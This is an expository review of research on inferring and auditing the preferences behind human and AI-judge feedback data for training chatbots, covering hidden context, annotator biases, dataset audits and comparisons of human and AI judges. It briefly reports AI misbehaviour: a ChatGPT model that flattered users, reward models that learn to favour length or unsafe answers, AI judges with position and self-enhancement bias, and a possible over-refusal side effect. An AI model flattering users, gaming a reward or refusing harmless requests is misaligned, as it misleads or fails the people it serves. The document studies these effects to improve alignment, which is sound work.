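Datasets usually pool many people's labels. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the labels but is missing from the model's input, most obviously the annotator's identity. In their example, a chatbot helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students.

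Suppose that 80% of users lose one point of benefit when a response covers the Pell Grant, and the other 20% gain ten. Covering it is better on average, by 1.2 points. But 80% of the labels favour the response without it, so an extraction algorithm would probably return "select the response that leaves out the Pell Grant". That principle matches four out of five labels, but it omits the strongest reason anyone in the dataset had, which is the ten-point gain for users who benefit from the information.

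Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry model trained on pooled labels ranks responses by their Borda count, the average chance of beating the alternatives. This voting rule ignores how much each voter cares. It gives the same ranking as average benefit if people's departures from the average follow the same distribution for every response. That is plausible for careless errors but implausible in the Pell Grant example. They also show that, in general, no algorithm can recover the average benefit from anonymous comparisons, however many it gets.

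The effect of pooling labels collected under different instructions can sometimes be detected. The researchers trained models that predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single number, then calculated the share of the variation in scores that the response itself accounts for. For one version of the model, this share was 0.89 on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, 0.77 on the harmlessness part and 0.53 on the two combined. The models had no information about which instruction lay behind a label, so the drop shows that they detected the conflict between the instructions. A low share is a good reason to look for subgroups before extracting a single constitution, although it doesn't identify them.

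The length-or-detail example has the same ambiguity. Ten people who each weigh both traits could produce the 7–3 split, but so could seven who look only at detail and three who look only at length. A single constitution suits the first group but not the second, which needs two. Distinguishing these cases would require several labels from each person, with annotators' identities recorded.

### Choices that don't reflect preferences

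So far, this section has assumed that annotators choose what they prefer, apart from some noise. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person as a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into behaviour and includes every bias. An observer sees only the behaviour, $p(R)$. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the person wants.

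One would hope to rule out such planners as contrived, but the paper argues that preferring simple explanations doesn't help. Let $-p$ be the planner that does for each set of wants what $p$ would do for the opposite set. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

and the two explanations are about equally simple. An annotator who always picks the longer response may want length and choose well, or want brevity and choose as badly as possible. The argument isn't fully rigorous, since it depends on what counts as a reasonable language for measuring simplicity. But more observations wouldn't weaken it, because it already assumes that the observer can predict the behaviour perfectly.

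We are all confident that annotators don't want the opposite of what they choose, but that confidence comes from outside the data. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs normative assumptions, and note that people must share many of them, since they often agree about who is being irrational. An inferred constitution depends on at least the assumption that annotators mostly pick what they would endorse on reflection.

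That assumption can fail in ordinary ways. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, imagine a smart pantry that reorders whatever its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos and used to limit how many they ate by buying small bags. The pantry correctly predicts that the owner will eat them and orders ever larger bags. It was meant to learn what the owner wants in the kitchen, but it has learned what the owner will eat. They use the term inversion problem for any task where the goal is to infer a mental state from data that contain only behaviour.

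Their best real example is Agan and colleagues' 2022 audit of Facebook. The algorithm that ranks posts placed those by friends of another race lower, even after the researchers controlled for users' interest in the content. Users' stated preferences showed no such gap, and neither did the algorithm that suggests new friends, where people choose more deliberately. In a laboratory version, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. An annotator working through hundreds of pairs may likewise pick the longer response because it looks more thorough at a glance. "Select the longer response" would then describe the annotator's choices accurately but not their values.

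### Explanations that merely sound right

Language models are good at explaining choices, even ones nobody made. The model in *From Weights to Words* generates reasons for both options in every pair, so a plausible reason for picking the winner is no evidence that anyone had it. The paper treats the model's ability to judge which reasons are plausible as an advantage. For example, if a student chose Brown University over Penn State, small classes are a likelier reason than Brown's place in the alphabet. Such judgments are usually sound, but a model that makes them is unlikely to propose that a voter picked a response because it was on the left, or because they stopped reading the other one halfway through, even when that was the reason.

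People's explanations of their own choices have a similar weakness. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had affected them when the researchers suggested it. In other experiments, observers who had only read about the situation gave much the same explanations as the participants. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were relying on common ideas about what influences people.

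Later critics narrowed the claim. Smith and Miller objected in 1978 that such experiments are designed to hide the real cause from participants, so participants' failure to name it shows little about ordinary decisions. Ericsson and Simon argued in 1980 that people can accurately report what they are attending to at the time, but are less reliable when explaining a decision afterwards. If they are right, a reason an annotator writes while comparing two responses is more likely to be accurate than one given on a questionnaire a week later.

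### Twenty-one categories of preference

Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, did more than most to check inferred reasons with people. They started with 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations and kept the 18,319 that were in English, had a single turn and didn't end in a tie. They gave GPT-4o each pair of responses and the user's choice, and had it list the most likely "stylistic" reasons for that choice. This produced 4,469 distinct preferences. GPT-4o then merged them in batches into 230 categories, and the researchers kept the 21 that appeared in at least 1% of the data.

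The most common categories were clarity (48% of the pairs), thoroughness (39%), accuracy (29%), conciseness (15%) and relevance (15%). Accuracy is an odd result for a prompt about style. The frequency of clarity is less surprising, because almost any preferred response can be described as clear.

Vodrahalli and colleagues state in their abstract that the 21 categories capture more than 89% of the variation in preferences between individuals. In the body of the paper, the figure is the share of GPT-4o's 4,469 suggestions that fall into those categories. The calculation doesn't use annotators' identities, so it can't measure how people differ. They also don't report how well the categories predict which response won.

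For the human check, 50 online raters each looked at 20 pairs. For each pair, they saw which response other people had preferred and ticked the likely reasons on a list of six. One option was GPT-4o's reason for that pair, four were reasons from other pairs, some with the same topic or category, and the last was "other reason(s)". Raters ticked GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time, far more often than a random one, and three language models ticked it more than 90% of the time. Raters chose "other" in 8.35% of cases, and the paper concludes from this that the categories cover over 90% of real human preferences.

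The survey is decent evidence that GPT-4o's reasons fit the pairs they came from, but weak evidence about why anyone voted as they did, because the raters were guessing at strangers' reasons. Nisbett and Wilson's observers also agreed with the participants, and both were wrong. The low rate of "other" answers is hard to interpret, since a rater who has found one believable reason on the list can stop there. A useful control would be to tell some raters that the losing response had won, and show them reasons GPT-4o wrote for that choice. If they also accepted those 70% of the time, the survey would be measuring how persuasive GPT-4o is.

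As further evidence, the researchers fine-tuned two small models on the pairs in each category, and the models improved significantly on nearly 40% of the traits. Training on the "concise" pairs shortened responses by 60%. The label therefore accurately describes the winning responses in those pairs as more concise, but this result doesn't show whether annotators chose them for that reason.

### Tests that separate rival principles

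Researchers know the true reasons behind the labels only when they plant the rules themselves, and the earlier experiments show that extraction can recover some planted rules. Those rules were easy to tell apart, though. In a harder test, researchers would label ordinary pairs by detail alone, keep the usual link between detail and length, and check which of the two the method returned. If it returned detail, that would show that the method can separate the two traits, but real annotators may have reasons unlike any that researchers think of planting.

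Editing responses gives more direct evidence of what causes annotators' choices. Researchers could replace some of a response's filler with facts, keeping the word count the same, and have annotators choose between the two versions. In a second set, they would add filler and no facts. If the first edit wins and the second doesn't, detail affects choices and length alone probably doesn't. Changing only one thing is difficult, since filler also makes a response repetitive, and new facts may be wrong. Edited pairs also show what can sway annotators, which may not be what decided the original pairs. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley-Terry model suits data in which winners and losers are drawn independently, which a response and its edited copy are not. Counting how often each kind of edit wins avoids this problem.

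A cheaper option is to choose existing pairs of responses on which the rival principles disagree. In the example, 500 random pairs would contain about 50 of these, so labeling only those 50 saves 450 labels. Fifty pairs would measure the more detailed response's win rate to within about 13 points, enough to distinguish 70% from 50%. Adding them to the original 100 would raise the smallest eigenvalue from 0.2 to 0.8. Pairs selected this way are unusual, so it helps to read some first, in case all the longer responses are rambling.

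Rerunning the extraction on different samples can show whether a principle is stable. If half the runs produce "longer" and the other half "more detailed", the data don't favour either. Getting "more detailed" every time is weaker evidence than it seems, because a proposer that tends to suggest detail over length will keep doing so. Having the same people judge some pairs again helps distinguish differences in taste from guessing, since people with steady tastes will repeat their earlier choices and people who are guessing often won't.

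The conditions under which people choose are also worth recording. Kleinberg and colleagues cite evidence that radiologists' errors may be up to 25% more common at the end of a shift, but as far as they know, no algorithm trained on radiologists' diagnoses takes fatigue into account. For preference data, a good start would be to record how long each choice took. If the length rule predicts quick choices much better than slow ones, it is probably a shortcut.

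Annotators can also give their own reasons, preferably as they choose and before they see any suggested ones. Those reasons still need checking against their behaviour. *From Weights to Words* sets a suitable standard by testing whether people's corrections to their inferred preferences improve predictions of held-out choices. If someone claims to value detail but keeps picking long, empty answers, their stated reason fails this test.

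### When prediction is enough

For some purposes, the annotators' reasons don't matter. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that the smart pantry would work perfectly well if the goal were to make people eat more. Skalse and colleagues state the general condition. Let $f(R)$ be the data that a reward function $R$ would produce, and $g(R)$ whatever someone wants to compute from it. If $R^*$ is the true reward function and $R'$ is any other, the ambiguity is harmless when

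$$f(R') = f(R^*) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R') = g(R^*)$$

Every explanation that fits the data has to lead to the same result. Labelling more pairs from the same source comes close to meeting this condition. Using "longer" when the annotators' actual reason was "more detailed" would change one label in ten, which may be tolerable when the labels are already noisy.

Training a chatbot on those labels is riskier, because training changes the responses. The original models seldom wrote long answers with little in them, so the two rules seldom disagreed. A model that earns reward for length can learn to write such answers, and the rules would then disagree often. Skalse and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for multi-step tasks. If actions have different consequences in the new environment, a reward function that fits the old data perfectly may be almost unconstrained in the new one. The proof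 relies on rewards that depend on what an action leads to, and practical reward models have other constraints, so the result doesn't predict how often training goes wrong. But it does mean that high accuracy on the old pairs doesn't guarantee accuracy on the new responses.

An auditor can report that length predicts the labels without knowing why, but a developer deciding what to do about it needs to know the annotators' reasons. If annotators pick long responses because they are rushed, giving them more time should help. If they like long responses, more time won't help, and the developer has to decide whether to overrule them.

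## Auditing human feedback for biases

Someone auditing a preference dataset looks for traits that annotators reward but the developer wouldn't want a model to learn. The auditor chooses the pairs, extracts and measures traits, reads examples of each one, and decides whether a model should have it. If not, the auditor changes the data, trains a model on the new version and tests it. Software can do most of this work, but it can't decide which traits a model should have. If annotators choose the longer response 60% of the time, calling that preference a bias requires a standard from outside the data, such as a safety policy, a fact-check or the instructions they received, because the data only record what they chose, which may differ from what they should have chosen.

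### Two habits an audit should catch

OpenAI rolled back a ChatGPT model in 2025 because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Findeis and colleagues found signs of a similar preference in public data when they ran Feedback Forensics on 10,000 English-language votes from Chatbot Arena, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the scoring model. In about 5% of pairs, one response was more inclined to agree with the user even when the user was wrong, and voters chose that response about 65% of the time. On PRISM, annotators chose the more agreeable response about 46% of the time. We can't tell from the Chatbot Arena votes what went wrong at OpenAI, but a developer that found the same pattern in its own feedback would have good reason to investigate.

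OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a second, stranger habit. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The habit became obvious only over several generations of models, because no test score dropped suddenly and a single "little goblin" could seem charming. According to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026), OpenAI traced the habit to the "Nerdy" personality that users could select, and had to specifically instruct its latest model to stop.

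An audit could easily miss something like this. Feedback Forensics has a standard list of 40 traits, which includes humour and creativity but not goblins. *Value Imprint* (2024), a technique by Obi and colleagues for auditing the human values in RLHF datasets, also examines attributes chosen in advance, according to Movva and colleagues. A proposer that reads individual pairs might suggest "select the response that mentions a goblin", but that principle would fall below the ICAI filter's 10% coverage threshold.

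Suppose that in 100 of 10,000 pairs, only one response mentions a creature, and that response wins 65 times. The trait's strength, which is coverage multiplied by agreement beyond chance, would be only 0.003. A split that uneven would occur by luck about 0.4% of the time, which isn't rare enough to be significant after correcting for tests of 400 principles. The auditor would have to notice the pattern, collect more responses that mention creatures, and test that one principle again. Comparing successive models is probably easier, since a word that becomes ten times more common stands out even if it is still rare.

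### Common traits and rare ones

Findeis and colleagues report strength, coverage and kappa for Arena and for about 8,000 PRISM conversations. The win rates in this table are calculated from their kappa values and cover only the pairs that the trait distinguishes.

| The response that... | Arena: coverage | Arena: wins | Arena: strength | PRISM: coverage | PRISM: wins | PRISM: strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
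| has more structured formatting | 71% | 62% | 0.17 | 20% | 73% | 0.09 |
| is more verbose | 96% | 58% | 0.16 | 94% | 64% | 0.26 |
| is more factually correct | 30% | 68% | 0.11 | 26% | 76% | 0.13 |
| is more concise | 47% | 40% | −0.09 | 79% | 36% | −0.23 |
| uses more formal language | 46% | 53% | 0.03 | 59% | 65% | 0.17 |
| is more polite | 42% | 51% | 0.01 | 58% | 63% | 0.15 |
| refuses to answer | 7% | 13% | −0.05 | 16% | 34% | −0.05 |
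| is more offensive | 0.7% | 87% | 0.005 | 2% | 29% | −0.01 |

Preferences in the two datasets are similar for length, formatting and accuracy, but differ for tone. PRISM's annotators preferred polite and formal answers, while Arena's voters hardly cared about either. PRISM's annotators also favored responses that raised ethical considerations, with a strength of 0.13 compared with zero on Arena. PRISM's contested topics may explain some of the difference.

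The last two rows matter most for a safety audit, but ranking by strength would put them low on the list. Refusals have the same strength in both datasets, yet a refusal won about one time in eight on Arena and one in three on PRISM. The more offensive response won about 61 of 70 Arena pairs, but that trait's strength is close to zero. Findeis and colleagues rank by strength because they think most users want to know about widespread traits. An auditor should also sort the list by win rate and set a minimum number of pairs.

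The row on factual accuracy is less reliable than the others. Two of the researchers labelled traits in 101 pairs to check Gemini's labels, which matched theirs 95% of the time on verbosity and 89% on formatting, but only 64% on factual accuracy. Gemini also tended to label longer, better formatted and more confident responses as more accurate. Those responses may really be more accurate, or these traits may have skewed the labels, in which case some of the 0.11 in that row is due to formatting and length.

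### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

The same measurements can also be used to compare models, by treating one model's responses as the ones the annotator chose. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick while a different, experimental version competed on Chatbot Arena. Outsiders couldn't query the experimental version, but the Arena team had published that version's answers. Findeis and colleagues gave the same prompts to the public version and compared the two sets of answers.

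The Arena version was more verbose in at least 97% of pairs (a strength of 0.97). It used more bold and italic text (0.96), sounded more enthusiastic (0.95), engaged more with the user (0.95) and used more personal pronouns (0.94). Its language was less formal (−0.37), and it followed the requested format slightly less strictly (−0.14).

The comparison is good evidence that the Arena ranking was for a noticeably different model from the one people could download, but much weaker evidence about why they differed. Meta may have tuned the model to win votes. Length and formatting fit that explanation, since Arena voters reward both, but enthusiasm had a strength of only 0.03 in the Arena votes, engagement 0.01 and personal pronouns −0.01. Those votes date from the summer of 2024, so tastes may have changed by the time the model competed.

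### What seven datasets reward

Movva and colleagues used WIMHF on seven datasets. The table lists the features with the largest estimated positive and negative effects on win rate, in percentage points, with the difference in length held constant. Tulu 3 is a mix of chatbot training data.

| Dataset | Largest increase | Largest decrease |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena | headings, lists and bold text (+19) | refusing the request (−31) |
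| Community Alignment | direct, practical suggestions (+36) | prose instead of lists (−48) |
| HH-RLHF | a neutral tone without profanity; withholding harmful advice (+14 each) | expressing uncertainty or deflecting; going along with violent or illegal requests (−14 each) |
| PRISM | an informative answer of several sentences (+44) | answering only "yes" (−32) |
| Reddit | concise, direct advice (+31) | a brief reply without substance (−12) |
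| PKU-SafeRLHF | a long, reflective answer (+10) | fulfilling a harmful request (−34) |
| Tulu 3 | coherent, fluent language (+43) | a short, minimal reply (−34) |

Most of these preferences are unsurprising, but some conflict. Annotators for HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF penalised responses that helped with harmful requests, while Arena's voters penalised refusals. Flippant jokes raised a response's chances of being preferred on Reddit and Arena but lowered them on HH-RLHF. A critical stance that emphasised harms did well on Reddit and badly on Community Alignment. Developers often combine several datasets for training, and Movva and colleagues warn that conflicting preferences may cancel out or affect the model in unexpected ways.

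WIMHF describes a strong preference for an informal tone on Arena, whereas Feedback Forensics gives casual language a strength of only 0.02. That score is low mostly because casual language distinguished the responses in just 12% of pairs. In those pairs, the more casual response won about 60% of the time.

### Reading the examples

Reading the response pairs behind a feature can change how we interpret it. On Community Alignment, responses that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, probably because annotators were rejecting irrelevant answers. One user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing response began by saying that sustainability should be at the forefront of fashion choices. Another asked for help building a website and got advice about its environmental impact. Three quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning,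 which also suggests that indifference to the environment doesn't explain the result.

A reward model trained on these labels might still penalise sustainability where it matters, such as in an answer about home insulation. To prevent this, the developer needs more pairs in which sustainability is relevant to the question. The existing pairs should not be relabelled, because the annotators chose sensibly.

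Examples also show how well a feature's name fits. WIMHF's refusal feature is active in 16% of Arena pairs, but an AI judge found an explicit refusal in only 8.8%, so at least 45% of the pairs where the feature is active contain no explicit refusal. This may be one reason WIMHF's 31-point effect is smaller than the gap in the Feedback Forensics data, where refusals lost about seven times out of eight.

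In the pairs with the highest values of the feature, one response refused and the other usually complied, often with toxic or sexual content. Voters nearly always chose the one that complied. Avoiding sexual descriptions also lowered a response's chances of winning by 14 points. That effect stayed the same when the researchers removed every pair with an explicit refusal, so voters weren't just annoyed by refusals.

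Some of the printed examples are clearly objectionable, including a story that implies sex with an animal. Another example is a comic interview with a plane-crash survivor who has apparently eaten the other passengers. Movva and colleagues treat the refusals as correct, but a developer who allows dark humour might agree with the voters about the interview. Whether the votes count as a bias therefore depends on the developer's policy.

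The wording of a principle can hide this kind of decision. In their search for biases, Findeis and colleagues tested hand-picked ICAI principles on about 13,000 pairs. "Select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched about 57% of the relevant labels on Arena and 58% on PRISM, and they describe both datasets as strongly favouring overly long responses. But the scoring model applied the principle to 97% of pairs in both datasets, and it is unlikely that nearly every pair contains an overly long response. The model was probably picking the longer one. The figures therefore show a modest preference for longer responses, but the test did not check whether those responses were too long, as "overly" implies.

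Other results from the same test depend on the setting. Responses that emphasised neutrality over information won 58% of the relevant pairs on PRISM and 41% on Arena. A user may want neutrality in a conversation about abortion but find it evasive when asking for a recipe.

Movva and colleagues also checked 5,000 written explanations from Community Alignment annotators against the features active in each pair. About 60% mentioned at least one of the four active features, compared with 33% for four random inactive ones. This suggests the features often describe something annotators noticed. However, the check ignored direction, so an explanation that praised a response for discussing AI would count as a match for "does not discuss AI".

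### Comparing groups of annotators

The PRISM paper reported that people born in one region ranked Mistral-7B higher than other participants did, and people born in another ranked Llama-2-7B lower. Findeis and colleagues used ICAI to look for reasons. They took 30 pairs in which the first group had preferred Mistral to another model, and 80 in which the second group had rejected Llama. Each group's constitutions reproduced that group's choices better than the default judge did, but didn't transfer well to the other group. The first group's constitutions favoured concise answers, while the second group's often favoured more detailed ones.

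These samples are too small to support strong conclusions. A rule that is right on 20 of 30 pairs could have a true accuracy from about 49% to 81%. The researchers also tested the rules on the same pairs they derived them from.

A bigger problem is how the pairs were selected. Mistral wins every pair in the first set, so "select the more concise response" may only describe how Mistral's answers differ from other models'. Extracting a constitution from other participants' votes for Mistral would be a useful control. If that constitution also favoured concise answers, concision wouldn't explain why this group liked Mistral more than others did. Findeis and colleagues warn that someone could pick whichever explanation supports a prejudice.

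Community Alignment has enough data for a better test. Movva and colleagues compared a regression with one weight per feature to another that let the weight vary by group. Reactions to sustainability differed by country and politics, while reactions to prose instead of lists differed by age, education and gender. The p-values are as low as about one in ten trillion, but the evidence is probably weaker than that, because the test seems to treat each choice as independent even though many came from the same people. A small p-value also doesn't mean that the groups differ by much.

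### Relabelling votes against refusals

In response to the Arena finding, Movva and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected responses in up to 1,000 pairs with the highest values of the refusal feature. They trained one reward model from Llama-3.2-3B on the original votes and another on the changed votes, and tested both models on RewardBench 2.

On the benchmark's safety questions, the model trained on the original votes was right 8.9% of the time. Random guessing would score 25%, so the model had learned to prefer unsafe answers. After 1,000 swaps, it scored 46.2%. This gain of 37 percentage points is the "37%" safety gain in the paper's abstract. Accuracy on the other parts of the benchmark, including maths and following instructions, stayed within the original model's margin of error.

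This is good evidence that a small set of votes caused much of the damage and that WIMHF can find them. But the improved model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong, and the researchers didn't train a chatbot with it. Swapping labels is a stronger intervention than deleting the pairs, because it teaches the model that refusing was the better choice. If the auditor isn't sure about some of the pairs, such as the one with the plane-crash survivor, deleting them is safer.

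Movva and colleagues also recalculated Arena's Elo ratings with 1,000 labels swapped. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 16 of the 30 models moved by at least 50 points. A 112-point gain would raise a model's chance of beating an equal opponent from 50% to 66%, which is a surprisingly large effect for 1,000 votes. The adjusted ranking combines visitors' votes with the auditor's view of safety, so it is best to publish it alongside the original.

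### Side effects of a correction

Correcting a preference for one trait usually changes the preferences for others. In the earlier example with 1,000 pairs, the response with a list won 60% of the time and the longer response won 64% of the time. Suppose a developer removes the preference for length by swapping the labels of 140 randomly chosen pairs that the longer response had won. The longer response now wins half the time. But most of the longer responses in those 140 pairs also had lists, so the win rate for lists falls to about 51%.

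That hardly matters if annotators were responding only to length, but it would if the second trait were one the developer wanted to keep, such as giving examples or getting the facts right. Both traits tend to go with length in the Arena data.

The refusal correction has a similar risk. Refusals are often short and cautious, so a model trained on the swapped labels might favour caution in general, or refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. A benchmark of unsafe requests won't detect this. The auditor should include harmless requests in the new test, and measure all the listed traits again in the corrected labels and in the responses of a model trained on them.

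## Comparing what human annotators and AI judges reward

AI judges cost much less than human annotators, and developers increasingly use them to produce preference data. If the two reward different traits, switching from humans to AI judges changes what a model learns. *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (2024) was one of the earlier attempts to find such differences. According to Wedgwood and colleagues, it tested traits that researchers had picked by hand. Their own study used sparse autoencoders to look for differences nobody had listed.

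### What a fair comparison needs

People and AI judges should label the same pairs, because two annotators with identical preferences can seem to have different ones if they label different data. Kitch and Shah (2026) prove in *Learning What Evaluators Value* that a linear regression can rank two criteria in the wrong order when some combinations of them are more common than others. Suppose reviewers accept only papers that are both novel and sound. Novelty will look unimportant if the sample has many novel but unsound papers, and soundness will look unimportant if it has many sound but unoriginal ones.

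Human annotators and AI judges should also see the same material. Wedgwood and colleagues kept only the first turn of longer conversations, so some Chatbot Arena voters may have been reacting to later turns that the AI judges never saw. AI judges should see each pair in both orders. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the second response 61% of the time, although the order was random, so position determined its choice in at least 22% of pairs. GPT-5.1 (53%) and Gemini 3 Flash (52%) leaned the same way but much less. When the order is random, this bias doesn't favour any particular trait, but it makes all of a judge's preferences look weaker.

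A comparison of human annotators and AI judges should use the same trait labels for both and report a confidence interval for the difference between a trait's effects on their choices. Suppose a trait distinguishes 3,500 pairs, and a human and an AI judge make the same choice in 70% of them. If each had judged a separate set of 3,500 pairs, the difference between the trait's two effects on win rate would have a margin of error of about 4.7 percentage points. Comparing their choices pair by pair reduces this to about 3.6 points.

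### Equal agreement, different criteria

The most common way to validate an AI judge is to report how often it agrees with people, but two judges with the same agreement rate can have different biases. Suppose people chose the longer response in 60 of 100 pairs. One judge disagrees with them on 20 pairs and picks the longer response in all 20, so it picks the longer response 80 times in total. Another judge also disagrees on 20 pairs, but ten in each direction, so it picks the longer response 60 times, as people did. Both judges have 80% agreement, but only the first would train a model to write longer answers than people's own choices would.

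In *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (2024), Oh, Kim and colleagues introduced PROFILE, a method for finding such differences. In one test, they scored pairs of Reddit post summaries on ten factors, such as length and whether the summary matched the post's formality. For each factor, they calculated how much more often a judge chose the summary with more of it than the one with less. They then ranked the factors for each judge and compared that ranking with the human one, using a correlation that is 1 when the orders match and about 0 when they are unrelated.

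Mixtral and a version of Tülu 2.5 agreed with people on 52.6% and 51.6% of preference pairs, but their rankings of the factors had correlations of 0.24 and 0.51 with the human ranking. The paper presents this as a difference that overall agreement misses. The example is shaky because the whole gap in correlation comes from the order of six of the 45 possible pairs of factors. Neither model chose much better than chance, so all their factor scores were close to zero and small errors could reorder them.

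GPT-4o agreed with people on 78% of pairs and ranked the factors in nearly the same order (0.82), but a ranking doesn't show how strong each preference is.

| The summary has more of... | People | GPT-4o as judge | GPT-4o as writer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the post's intent | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| the post's level of formality | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| length | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| words that aren't in the post | −0.17 | −0.21 | 0.51 |

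For the last column, Oh and colleagues had GPT-4o write five summaries that would deserve scores from 1 to 5, and treated the summary with the higher intended score as preferred. Summaries with higher intended scores were almost always longer. Adding length may be the easiest way to write five versions of different quality, but the gap between the last two columns is still a good reason not to infer a judge's criteria from how the same model writes.

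### Experts, non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo

MultiPref comes close to the ideal design, because its three kinds of annotator all labelled the same pairs. Findeis and colleagues measured trait strengths on 10,000 of its pairs, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the scoring model. The table gives the five traits on which the annotators differed most. For the human columns, they split the labels into two sets, and comparing the sets also shows how stable the figures are.

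| The response that... | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4-Turbo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| is more verbose | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| has more structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
| uses more formal language | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 |
| is more concise | −0.26, −0.27 | −0.31, −0.32 | −0.32 |
| uses more bold and italic text | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.21 |

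All three groups reward the same traits, and the differences are modest. If one response in every pair were more verbose, strengths of 0.30 and 0.38 would mean that the more verbose response won 65% and 69% of the time. The 95% intervals are about 0.02 either way, so GPT-4-Turbo and the non-experts are indistinguishable on length. GPT-4-Turbo's stronger preference for formal language and bold text is clearer.

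Findeis and colleagues suggest that AI judges may follow simpler rules than people do, and that non-experts may follow simpler rules than experts. For example, an expert who checks a tax calculation will sometimes prefer the answer with less formatting because its numbers are right, which weakens the measured preference for formatting.

Random guessing would also weaken an annotator's measured preferences, all in the same proportion. An annotator who had exactly GPT-4-Turbo's preferences but guessed on one pair in five would have a verbosity strength of 0.30, like the experts. But the experts' strength is about 82% of GPT-4-Turbo's for verbosity and only 62% for formal language, so guessing probably isn't the whole explanation.

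A third explanation is that Gemini and GPT-4-Turbo apply similar criteria for each trait. If both classify the same phrases as formal and experts judge formality differently, GPT-4-Turbo's choices will match Gemini's labels better than the experts' choices do, even if the experts value formality just as much. This is a serious possibility for formal language. Having people label formality in a few hundred pairs would test it. It is less likely for length, which is hard to misjudge.

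PROFILE avoids the problem for length by counting words with a program. On the Reddit summaries, Gemini 1.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B all favoured length more than people did (0.38 to 0.45, compared with 0.26). On answers to questions about academic life, they favoured it less (0.05 to 0.07, compared with 0.15). Only the AI judges could declare a tie, which lowers their scores somewhat, but AI judges don't seem to favour length more than people do on every task.

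### Three newer judges on 27,734 pairs

The pairs that Wedgwood and colleagues gave to GPT-5.1, Claude and Gemini also have human labels. Each judge agreed with the human label on 68% to 70.5% of pairs, and with the other judges on about 82%.

These figures imply that the judges tend to disagree with people on the same pairs. If two judges each disagree with people on about 30% of pairs but with each other on only 18%, they must both reject the human choice on about 21%. So when one judge rejects the human choice, the other does too about 70% of the time, compared with 30% if their disagreements with people were independent.

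The judges may share a bias, or the human label may be one that most other people would reject. The second explanation matters because human labels are noisy. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) reports that people agreed with each other only 64.6% of the time on MT-Bench, another set of chatbot comparisons, so 70% agreement with an AI judge isn't low by that standard.

The SAE features show more clearly where the judges differ from people. The effects are changes in win rate, with length held constant.

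- On refusals, both GPT-5.1 and Claude were about six points less favourable than people to responses that fulfilled "inappropriate or harmful" requests. For requests that were only "potentially sensitive", Claude was about four points less favourable, while the other two were close to people. Claude was also the only annotator that marked down responses for taking a personal stance without mentioning the limits of AI.

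- Concreteness divided people from all three judges. A focus on structures, traditions and measurable processes, as opposed to flexibility and uncertainty, helped a response with every judge and hurt it with people.

- On empathy, the two sides differ only in degree. Both preferred responses about emotions, empathy or spirituality to responses about personal growth and resilience, and the judges' preference was at least seven points stronger. The paper's introduction says that humans tend to value personal growth, which is true only in comparison with the judges.

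The smallest of these gaps may not be real. The paper gives a 90% interval for each annotator's effect but not for the difference between annotators, and it highlights only the notable gaps from comparisons across 18 features and three judges. A feature of average frequency is active in about 3,500 of these pairs, which gives the 3.6-point margin calculated above. Claude's four-point gap on sensitive requests is therefore borderline, while the six- and seven-point gaps are more reliable.

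GPT-5.1 also chose responses from OpenAI models 12 points more often than people did. Wedgwood and colleagues call this evidence of self-enhancement bias, the tendency of a model to prefer responses from models like itself. They add that the feature about harmful requests probably explains some of the gap, because it was active in about 25% of the pairs in which GPT-5.1 chose the OpenAI response and people didn't. We would need to know how often the feature is active in other pairs to judge that. It would be more useful to know how often Claude and Gemini chose the OpenAI responses, which the paper doesn't report. If they also did so 12 points more often than people, the cause would be a preference shared by AI judges rather than self-enhancement bias.

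### Worse than a coin toss on Reddit

In a second experiment, GPT-5.1 judged 10,418 pairs of Reddit comments giving academic or legal advice. It agreed with Reddit users only about 30% of the time. It must have systematically chosen the less popular comment, because agreement this low across so many pairs can't be luck. One unusual voter can't explain it either, since the labels in this kind of data are collective preferences, as Stanford describes them for an earlier version of the dataset.

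Wedgwood and colleagues describe differences in taste that could lower agreement. They found that Reddit users preferred short, informal academic advice, while GPT-5.1 preferred long, formal advice. On legal questions, users favoured taking action, such as suing or installing surveillance cameras, while GPT-5.1 was more cautious. But the paper doesn't explain why agreement was so far below 50%, when the same model agreed with people 70% of the time on the other data.

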